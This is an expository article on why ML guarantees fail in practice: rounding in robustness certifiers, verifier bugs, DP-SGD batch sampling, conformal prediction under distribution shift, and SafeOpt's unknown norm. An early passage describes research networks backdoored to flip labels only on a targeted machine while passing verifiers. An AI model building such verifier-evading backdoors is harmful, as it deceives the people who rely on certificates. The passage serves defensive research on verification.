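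The altered network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found another image within that radius that the program labelled differently. The same alteration to a CIFAR-10 network made 370 certificates false, or 7.9%. The same search found no false certificates on the untampered networks. Murray did find counterexamples for those networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

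Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on different machines. Such a network can use a sum like the one above, which gives 0 on one computer and 1 on another, to detect the targeted machine and switch every label there. Anyone who verifies the exact version sees a harmless network. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested missed such backdoors. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

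Rounding therefore poses little risk at the usual radii for a company that trained its own classifier, but it is a real risk for one that downloaded the network from a stranger and relies on a certificate to decide whether to use it.

### What sound arithmetic costs

The fix is to account for rounding in the proof. Jin and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the range is guaranteed to contain the exact result. Their attacks on random linear classifiers then stopped working. A full solution has to cover rounding in both the certifier's calculation and the network's.

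Murray's method covers both. Like *LipNeXt*, it relies on a limit to how fast a network's output can change. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a rival, and let L be the most that this lead can shrink per unit of distance. With exact numbers, the label is safe within radius r if

m > L · r

No such L exists for a program that rounds, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray therefore keeps the L of the exact network and adds two error terms:

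m > L · r + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds how much rounding can change the lead for the original image, and E₂ does the same for every other image within r. The certifier calculates both layer by layer. At each layer, the error from earlier layers is multiplied by at most the layer's greatest stretching factor, and the layer's own rounding adds a little more. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

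The extra terms make certificates harder to get. The table shows the share of test cases certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision, measured the difference between the two runs, and used it to tighten the error terms.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
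| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because the error terms grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 photographs are large relative to the radius. A network of the same design lost only 1.2 percentage points on the 62-class EMNIST task.

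Checking one image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, did much worse in its single-precision mode, certifying correct answers for 90% of the MNIST images but at most 0.02% in each of the other four image sets. In double precision, neither program lost any certificates by accounting for rounding. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, neither could certify anything. This gap matters in practice because many accelerators use short formats to save time.

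### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

A bug can also make a verifier unsound. Such bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult verification problem. In the 2023 verification competition, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in one set, and no other verifier found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested verifiers for bugs by creating problems with known answers. They trained small networks to give a wrong label at a chosen point and the right label everywhere around it. The wrong labels cover such small regions that standard attacks miss them, so a verifier has to attempt a proof. A verifier that reports such a network as robust must have a bug, because the chosen point is a known counterexample.

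Tests with 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks found errors in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both use. Some networks shrink an image by averaging small windows of it, and the library assumed that the step from one window to the next always equals the window's width. When it didn't, the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed the bug, because both gave the same false results. The developers have since fixed it.

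*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the α,β-CROWN team entered problems of this kind in the next competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN solved 59 of that year's 60 soundness problems and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight. Vibecheck, which its makers describe as "vibe-coded" (written largely by AI), solved 53 without a penalty. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems with one penalty, and NeuralSAT solved 2,637 with 94. Some penalties may be for a missing counterexample rather than a false proof, but the differences between verifiers are still large.

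The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample when computers round numbers. Under the earlier rules, an input could miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance and still count, so two verifiers could correctly report opposite results for the same problem. The 2026 rules fix the software that runs the network and require the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output then misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but its counterexample does not refute another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computer.

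Planted counterexamples can expose bugs in a verifier, but a verifier that passes the test may still have others. The organisers therefore hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Murray's work also has a gap, because the theory is machine-checked but the 2,000 lines of Python that issue the certificates are not.

### Privacy calculated for different batches

Differential privacy has its own version of the problem. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

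P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Suppose D contains Anna's record and D′ does not. If δ is negligible, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with her record as without it. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and 7 for ε = 2. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether Anna's record was included.

The standard algorithm for training neural networks privately is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It works through the data in small batches. For each record in a batch, it calculates how the network's parameters should change to fit that record better, and shortens this change if it exceeds a fixed length. It sums the changes, adds random noise to the total, and uses the result to update the network. Choosing the batches at random gives extra privacy, because an observer does not know which steps used a particular person's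 record.

The amount of extra privacy depends on how the program draws the batches. With a million records and 10,000 steps, Poisson subsampling gives every record a 1-in-10,000 chance of entering each batch, independently of other records and other batches. Anna's record may enter several batches or none, and batch sizes vary. Shuffling puts all the records in random order and cuts the list into 10,000 batches of 100, so her record enters exactly one. Poisson subsampling is easier to analyse because the steps are independent. Programmers prefer shuffling because it avoids reading records from scattered places in a huge file and machine-learning hardware works best with batches of equal size.

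Practitioners usually shuffled the data but reported the ε for Poisson subsampling. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged assuming independent picks "for ease of analysis". Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the difference can be large. With 10,000 steps, a δ of one in a million and a noise level of 0.5, Poisson subsampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives one above 10.99. For Anna's record, the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to almost 60,000. A fixed order gives an ε of about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no privacy here. At a noise level of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

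Shuffled batches leak more here because they all have the same size and Anna's record must be in one of them. The results from the other batches can therefore help to reveal which batch contains hers. Chua and colleagues constructed a dataset and a calculation for which this happens. Their figures describe that worst case, which ε is meant to cover, and do not show that anyone extracted a real person's data. Shuffling is better for large enough values of ε, where it has the smaller δ. But a company that shuffled its data and published an ε of 1.96 had no proof of that number.

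Researchers have since worked on both the program and the proof. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to training that passes over the data many times and again found substantial gaps. They also developed a way to run Poisson subsampling on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses shuffling directly and derives limits that also apply to Poisson subsampling, up to constant factors. Practice has changed more slowly. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found that leading programs often shuffled the data but reported guarantees for Poisson subsampling, and according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), developers of many large-scale programs still prefer shuffled batches.

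### Chips, compilers and drivers

More careful proofs can remove most assumptions of this kind. A published standard gives the rules for rounding, and the code that selects the batches is open to inspection, so mathematicians can reason about both without collecting data about the outside world. Engineers can also change the program to suit the proof. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values to multiples of a fixed step, as in whole-number arithmetic, so that the program can round away any error.

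These proofs still assume that the computer does arithmetic by the same rules as the proof. A compiler may merge several operations into one, which changes where the rounding happens, and a new driver may include a different routine for multiplying matrices. Murray's theory does not yet cover merged operations, routines written for particular hardware, or accelerators with reduced precision. In the experiments, Murray avoided the popular TensorFlow software because its single-precision mode replaces extremely small numbers with zero.

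Jia and Rinard recommend stating explicitly which implementations a sound verifier's results apply to. An operator who updates a driver would then know that the certificate may no longer apply. A defective chip is harder to deal with, because it can violate the proof's assumptions without any change to the software. The guarantee therefore still depends on Hoare's condition that the electronics be reliable.

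## When new data differ from the calibration data

Conformal prediction produces sets of answers, and the theorem behind it assumes that the calibration cases resemble those that come later. Nobody can confirm this by reading code, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works, and rounding does not break the guarantee as long as the same program handles every case.

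### Split conformal prediction step by step

Suppose a courier company has a model that predicts how many hours each parcel will take. The company wants to give customers a range of times that contains the true one for 90% of parcels. The most common way to do this is split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. Set aside 99 past deliveries that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration data.
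2. Give each of them a score that is higher the worse the prediction was. Here the score is the error in hours.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 6 hours.
4. For each new parcel, report every delivery time that would give a score at or below the threshold. If the model predicts 30 hours, the range is 24 to 36 hours.

The same steps work for a classifier, where the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives a label. With a threshold of 0.8, the prediction set contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

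The guarantee can be proved by ranking the new parcel's score with the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the 100 deliveries are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it takes one of the first 90, so the range contains the true time with probability 90/100. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

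With n calibration scores and an accepted failure rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the true answer, is at least k/(n + 1). With only eight calibration deliveries and a 90% target, k would be 9. As there is no ninth score, the company would have to report every possible time.

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to conclude that every place in the ranking is equally likely. Independent draws from a single unchanging source are exchangeable, but deliveries before and during a postal strike are not. If 40% of parcels during the strike miss their predicted time by more than 6 hours, coverage falls to 60%. The guarantee then no longer holds, and customers who rely on the ranges have no warning.

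The calibration data also have to be new to the model. If the company had trained the model on these deliveries, the model's errors on them would probably be unusually small, and its error on a new parcel would tend to rank near the top. More generally, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can have a certified accuracy above 99% on an audit dataset known in advance but be right on less than 30% of fresh data.

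Like the statistical certificate for the robot arm, the 90% depends on which calibration data happen to be drawn. About two times in three, the long-run coverage will be within 3 percentage points of 90% with 99 scores, and within 1 point with 1,000.

### Average coverage and individual cases

The 90% coverage of a prediction set is an average over all patients. The theorem does not guarantee a 90% chance that the set contains a particular patient's diagnosis, though a patient may read it that way. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) give a hypothetical example in which 95% of a skin clinic's patients are white and 5% are black. The guarantee still holds if coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients, because the average is just over 90%.

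A gap of this kind appeared in real photographs of seven skin conditions. With 500 calibration images, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and too low for the other six, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A doctor would want higher coverage for melanoma than for moles. Every assumption held, so the problem is that the guarantee applies to overall coverage and not to coverage for each condition. The robot hand that failed mainly when carrying a heavy tool had the same problem.

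Coverage is especially likely to fall short for rare categories. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested three networks on photographs of more than 1,000 plant species. The rarest 80% of species made up only 11% of the images. Overall coverage was 90%, as intended, but between 43% and 74% of species fell below that, depending on the network and the type of score. Some of these shortfalls are probably due to chance, since a few species had hardly any test images.

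The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each group. For one of the networks and one type of score, this cut the share of species below target from 57% to 2%, but the average prediction set grew from 4 species to 644. With few calibration images per species, the thresholds have to be very conservative. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a hospital would need separate calibration data for every combination of disease, sex and skin colour. A hospital with that many labelled images might do better to use them to train a more accurate classifier.

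High coverage can also be useless. Suppose a test has two possible results, benign and malignant. A method that returns both for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10% has exactly 90% coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues also warn against treating sets with a single label as reliable diagnoses. Such predictions are often more accurate than the rest, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

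### How much coverage a change can cost

Small departures from exchangeability weaken the guarantee by a limited amount. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the loss of coverage using total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same result. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart.

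For n calibration cases, the bound is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

The distance d₁ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the scores before and after swapping the new case with the first calibration case. The other distances are defined the same way for the other calibration cases. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution, so every distance is 0 and the original guarantee holds.

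A simpler version covers a single switch from one source of data to another. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that coverage then changes by at most the total variation distance between the two sources. This is because "the score is at or below the threshold" is an event, and by definition no event's probability can differ between the sources by more than that distance. If the distance between normal parcels and parcels during the strike is 0.05, coverage is at least 85%, but at a distance of 0.9 the bound allows coverage to fall to zero.

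Barwise's hope that nearly true axioms lead to nearly true conclusions has been proved for conformal prediction, but not for most of the guarantees in earlier sections. The result is less useful when failures must be very rare, because the same loss is subtracted from the coverage target however strict that target is. If the permitted failure rate is one in a thousand, a distance of just 0.01 between the calibration and new data distributions allows eleven failures in a thousand.

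The distance is also hard to find because it depends on future scores, which depend on true answers that nobody has yet. Correia and Louizos say that estimating it is impractical without knowing the two distributions. Barber and colleagues left open whether anyone could tell from the data that coverage is about to fail. An operator therefore needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the change is small. A change can also raise coverage, for instance if the model's errors become smaller over time.

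Barber and colleagues showed how exchangeability affects coverage by shuffling real data. They predicted electricity flow between two Australian states, using records from 1996 to 1999 and a version of conformal prediction that needs no separate calibration set. With the records in their original order, coverage was 85.2% instead of the target 90%, and most of the loss came in a long middle stretch when the flow was harder to predict. After they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%.

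### Eight supply-chain tasks during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found coverage losses much larger than five percentage points in supply-chain records from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each of the eight tasks was to fill in a detail of an order, such as the payment terms or the plant that would supply the goods. For each task, Lee trained 50 models on records from before February 2020, varying only the random numbers used in training. Lee calibrated the models on the first half of the records from February to July 2020, with a coverage target of 90%, then measured coverage on the second half and on records from after July 2020.

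| Detail to predict | Possible answers | Coverage, second half of the February–July records | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms of an order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms of an item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
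| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

All eight guarantees were void after July, but the results ranged from no harm to almost total failure. Models for the same task could differ widely. Most of the shipping-point models kept coverage near 90%, but a minority failed badly and pulled the average down to 72.7%. Half of the sales-group models had coverage of about 0.5% or less.

Lee repeated the experiment on earlier records, training on 2018, calibrating on the first half of 2019 and testing on the second. Coverage fell by at most 2 percentage points, so the ordinary passage of time does not seem to explain the collapse. The pandemic may not fully explain it either. The models for shipping conditions and sales groups relied most on the sales document number, and hardly any of these numbers appear in both the training and the later records. Leaving this input out might have prevented some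 of the drop in coverage.

In the three worst tasks, the models became more confident after July and their prediction sets shrank, even though the sets now usually excluded the true answer. Anyone monitoring the models' uncertainty to detect the failure would have been misled.

Standard tests for distribution shift, a difference between the processes that generated the calibration data and the new data, did not help much. All three tests that Lee ran raised the alarm on all eight tasks, including the sales-office task, which lost only 0.1 percentage points of coverage. The strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (correlation at most 0.19). Lee had set the alarm threshold for one test at 0.002 instead of the usual 0.1, so its eight alarms are not surprising. The weak correlation does not depend on that threshold, though eight tasks are too few to measure it precisely.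 It also makes sense in theory, because a change in the data affects coverage only if it changes the scores, and many changes do not.

Lee proposes a different warning sign: how heavily a model relies on its single most important input. Across these tasks and eight others, models that relied more heavily on one input lost more coverage, with a correlation of 0.85. Lee derived the 40% alarm level from the supply-chain tasks, and it flagged one of the two other datasets where coverage fell badly. The pattern was much weaker for other kinds of model, such as neural networks, so for now the warning sign is only a promising lead for one popular family of models.

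### New clinics, patients and pictures

Hospitals often use medical classifiers that were developed without any of their data. Mehrtens and colleagues tested how this affects coverage, using microscope images of tissue from five clinics. They trained networks to detect tumours in images from three of the clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on further images from those three clinics but fell below it on images from the other two. Clinics prepare and scan their samples differently, which can change a model's scores even when the disease looks the same to a pathologist.

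Coverage also fell below the guaranteed level when Mehrtens and colleagues changed only the proportion of tumours in a test set drawn from the original clinics' images. The hypothetical skin clinic shows how this happens. If the same classifier were used in a clinic where half the patients were black, average coverage would fall from 90% to 77%, even though coverage within each group stayed at 92% and 62%. A gap between groups that the average hides in one hospital can therefore pull the average below the guaranteed level in another. This kind of change is easy to overlook because each image still looks normal.

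Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the coverage. This is the most straightforward remedy, because it makes the assumption true again instead of trying to do without it. However, somebody has to label images from every new site.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how far coverage can fall when models are used on a new population without recalibration. Models for chronic kidney disease had 97% coverage on data like those used for calibration, against a target of 90%. On records from a different hospital population, coverage was between 22% and 25%. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and that answer was wrong for roughly three quarters of them. The study recommends monitoring coverage to detect such problems. This is sensible, but it works only once doctors know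 the true diagnoses of enough new patients, and by then some of them may have been harmed.

Image classifiers had shown the same weakness earlier. In their 2023 tests, Kasa and Taylor calibrated six networks for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then applied the same thresholds to other image collections. On a new test set whose makers had copied the original selection process as closely as they could, the simplest method covered only about 81%. On drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, it covered between 50% and 58%. More accurate networks generally kept more of their coverage, so today's models would probably do better on these images. The guarantee still would not hold, because greater accuracy does not make the data exchangeable.

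*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods for producing prediction intervals on seven datasets. The target coverage, meaning the share of intervals that contain the true value, was 95%. The tests required predictions outside the range of the earlier data, such as the strength of concrete more than 28 days old from tests on younger concrete, or the output of a power plant in hotter weather than any in its records. When calibration and test data came from the same conditions, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Under the harshest shifts, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Some of these 11 had no conformal guarantee, and none was consistently better than the others.

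### Reweighting the calibration data

Calibration cases that more closely resemble the new case can be given more weight when setting the threshold. The ordinary method gives equal weight to every calibration score and to the new case's unknown score, which it treats as infinitely large to be safe. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. A weighted version applies the same rule with unequal weights.

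Barber and colleagues choose the weights in advance. For data that arrive in sequence, each observation might count 1% less than the one after it. Their bound on the coverage loss averages the distances using these weights, so old, unrepresentative cases reduce coverage only slightly. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance per observation, the loss is at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change the bound is larger, and it takes about 300 observations to fall below 5 points.

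On the electricity data, these weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When Barber and colleagues also weighted recent records more heavily in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than they had been without any weights. Improving the model can therefore be better than widening its intervals.

The method did less well on the 2020 American presidential election. Barber and colleagues used results from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote had changed in 1,957 counties elsewhere, as a newsroom might while results are still coming in. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of the counties instead of 90%. Giving more weight to counties with a similar population in 2016 raised this to 82.0%, and also using the weights in the model raised it to 84.0%. Fixed weights help only if the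 person choosing them knows roughly which old cases resemble the new ones, and matching counties by population was apparently not enough here.

A method by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues can restore the full guarantee, but it needs two stronger assumptions. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, so that only the mix of inputs changes. The operator must also know the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common each input is in the new data than in the calibration data. The method then weights each calibration score by its input's likelihood ratio.

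Suppose 10% of the courier's calibration parcels went to rural addresses, but 50% of new parcels do. Each rural calibration parcel gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each urban one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold then reflects the new mix, provided rural parcels are as hard to predict as before. If a different driver has taken over the rural routes, the weights are still correct but the guarantee no longer holds.

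The weighted calibration data can also contain too little information for a useful prediction. If only one of the 99 calibration parcels was rural, it gets a weight of about 50, the 98 urban parcels together get about 50, and a new rural parcel gets another 50. A third of the total weight then belongs to the new parcel's unknown score, so no finite threshold covers 90% of the weight. The method therefore has to report every possible delivery time, which is reasonable because one delivery is not enough evidence about rural routes.

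Lawal and colleagues found that, under the harshest shifts, the reweighted method gave no finite interval for 85% of cases on average. When it did give one, coverage was mostly close to 95%, but for concrete it was only 67% of the few cases with finite intervals. Better estimates of the likelihood ratio would not have produced more finite intervals. Under milder shifts, where Lawal and colleagues knew the exact ratio, using it left just as many cases without one.

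Their air-pollution data show a more dangerous situation. A model was trained on readings taken before December 2004 to estimate carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor on an Italian city street, and was then used through the winter. On any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the earlier range, so the inputs looked normal. But the cold and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relationship between its readings and the carbon monoxide level. No weighting of inputs can correct for that change, and because the inputs look normal, the reweighted method still gives finite intervals, without a valid guarantee.

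Outside such experiments, the likelihood ratio is usually unknown, and estimates of it can be poor. Correia and Louizos tested estimated ratios on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other distortions. At the strongest level of distortion, ordinary conformal prediction produced sets of about 3 labels, which contained the correct label for 29.8% of images. Reweighting raised this coverage to only 48.2%. They also calibrated on correctly labelled images with the same distortions, which gave 89.7% coverage, but the average set then contained 339 of the 1,000 labels. The sets had to be this large because the network could no longer recognise many of the pictures.

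Correia and Louizos also developed weights that need only unlabelled images from the new source. They use the scores of all possible labels to bound the true scores, then choose weights that minimise the worst-case loss of coverage. The better of two versions reached 84.0% coverage at the strongest distortion, with sets averaging 266 labels. They warn that when the data have hardly changed, the correction can do worse than no correction. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, also work without labels from the new source. They derive a lower bound on coverage by assuming a limit on how much the images within each class have changed, and their sets are also larger.

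Weighting is more practical when only disease rates change. If a hospital knows from past records how common each disease is, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend resampling or weighting the calibration images to match those rates. This assumes that each disease looks the same in the new images as in the calibration images, and a new scanner could change that.

### Moving the threshold after each outcome

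Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about how the data change, but the operator has to learn the true answer soon after each prediction. The method then makes the next prediction set a little larger if the last one missed the true answer and a little smaller if it didn't.

More exactly, the method aims for a failure rate αₜ at step t and then updates it:

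αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here α is the failure rate the operator wants, mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the next αₜ by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. If αₜ starts at 0.1, twelve misses in a row push it below zero. The next prediction set then contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss.

The proof consists of adding up the updates. After T predictions,

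average of the mₜ = α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with αₜ₊₁ taken at t = T

The value of αₜ always stays close to the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains everything and cannot miss, which pushes αₜ back up. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, which pushes αₜ back down. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows. After 10,000 predictions with these settings, the share of misses is within one percentage point of 10%, no matter how the data changed.

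This guarantee is remarkable for such a simple rule, but long-run coverage is a weak property. A method that reported every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time would also have 90% coverage. The misses can also be clustered, so at the start of the postal strike, many customers would get ranges that are too narrow before the method adjusted.

The need to learn the correct answers promptly rules out some uses. A courier knows when each parcel arrives, but a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy and may never learn whether patients it sent home had tumours. If doctors order biopsies mainly when the classifier reports a possible tumour, the hospital will learn about false alarms much more often than missed tumours.

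Lee tried the adaptive method on the supply-chain tasks, where the true answers were available. It raised coverage by 48 percentage points for shipping conditions, 60 for payment terms and 72 for sales groups. Only the shipping-condition sets remained usable, each containing about 30% of the 45 possible answers. In a single trial, retraining the models every three months raised coverage less, by 19 points for shipping conditions and 2 for sales groups.

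A different score, which penalises long lists of unlikely labels, limited the loss for sales groups to about 10 points, but the average set still contained 232 of the 459 groups. The same score made the loss for shipping conditions slightly worse. With the adaptive method, the sales-group sets contained between 74% and 89% of all groups, so a clerk would still have to choose from at least 340.

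## When safe learning depends on a quantity nobody knows

Adaptive conformal prediction improves by making mistakes, which is acceptable when a mistake means a late parcel, but in reinforcement learning a mistake can wreck a machine. A reinforcement-learning program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. A robot can learn to walk this way, but it usually falls many times first.

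Falls in a simulator do no damage, but Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that accurate simulators are rare for many real tasks. Without one, a robot has to do some of its learning in the real world, where every policy it tries must be safe. Researchers call this safe exploration. It requires some prior knowledge of the environment, because otherwise the only way to find out that an action is dangerous is to take it. In the proofs, this knowledge is often a number that somebody has to supply, and if the number is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

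### Average cost and the cost of each run

Many methods limit a policy's average cost, where cost measures the damage done or the rules broken in a run. Suppose the limit is 1. One policy has a cost of 1 in every run, while another has a cost of 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Both average 1 and meet the limit, but if a cost of 1 is a scratched floor and a cost of 100 is a broken leg, nobody would consider the two policies equally safe.

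A per-run limit separates the two policies. It requires

P(cost of a run ≤ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

and the second policy fails it for any δ below 1%. The average limit does give some protection against disasters. If costs cannot be negative, at most one run in 100 can cost 100 or more, since those runs alone would otherwise push the average above 1. A factory with 1,000 runs a day could still have ten such disasters daily.

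Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, considers limits on average cost unsuitable where safety is critical. These limits are popular because they require little. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a program that treats safety as part of its training goal can learn from experience and needs no model of the system. But it can behave dangerously while it learns, especially at the start.

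### How SafeOpt extends its safe range

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, aims for the stronger guarantee that, with high probability, every trial is safe. It searches for the device setting x with the highest score f(x), where the function f is unknown and each trial returns the score plus measurement noise. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h, and the user must supply at least one safe setting to start. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

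Suppose an engineer is tuning a dial on a walking robot, the score must stay at 50 or above, and 3 is a safe setting. SafeOpt repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the score at every setting from the trials so far.
2. Draw a band around the estimate that should contain the true score.
3. Extend the safe set. If the band's lower edge at setting 3 is 62, and the score changes by at most 10 points per unit of the dial, then every setting within 1.2 of it is safe, because 62 − 10 × 1.2 = 50.
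4. Consider the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the safe set further, and try the one where the band is widest.

The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the scores at two settings are related, and the relation is usually stronger the closer the settings are. From the trials, the Gaussian process calculates a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested settings and large elsewhere. The band is

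μ(x) ± β · σ(x)

For the guarantee to hold, the true function has to lie inside the band at every setting and after every trial, with a probability of, say, 99%. Two standard deviations are generally too few for that. The proof uses a scaling factor such as

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

The second term allows for noise. R limits how widely the noise varies, λ is the noise variance used in the estimate, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and K contains the kernel's value for each pair of tested settings. An engineer can choose, calculate or reasonably estimate all of these.

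The first term, ‖f‖, is the norm of the unknown function, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. With a common type of kernel, a function with one smooth bump of height 5 and nothing else has a norm of 5. Two such bumps far apart give √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, and four give 10. A bump at settings nobody has tried also raises the norm, so the engineer would have to know about it before the first trial.

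### Constants in place of the norm

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proven value for β, the factor that scales the width of the confidence band. Earlier formulas for β gave such wide bands that the program could hardly explore, so programmers set it to a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. For a function with a norm of 10, the formula always gives a β above 10, so a constant of 2 makes the band less than a fifth as wide as the proof requires.

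To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and simulated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, the function left the band in 27% of the data sets on average. The rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range where the band had to contain the function, so many of the violations may have been far from any measurement.

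A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The last column shows how good the final setting was, where 0% is a score at the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible score.

| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Quality of final setting |
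|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

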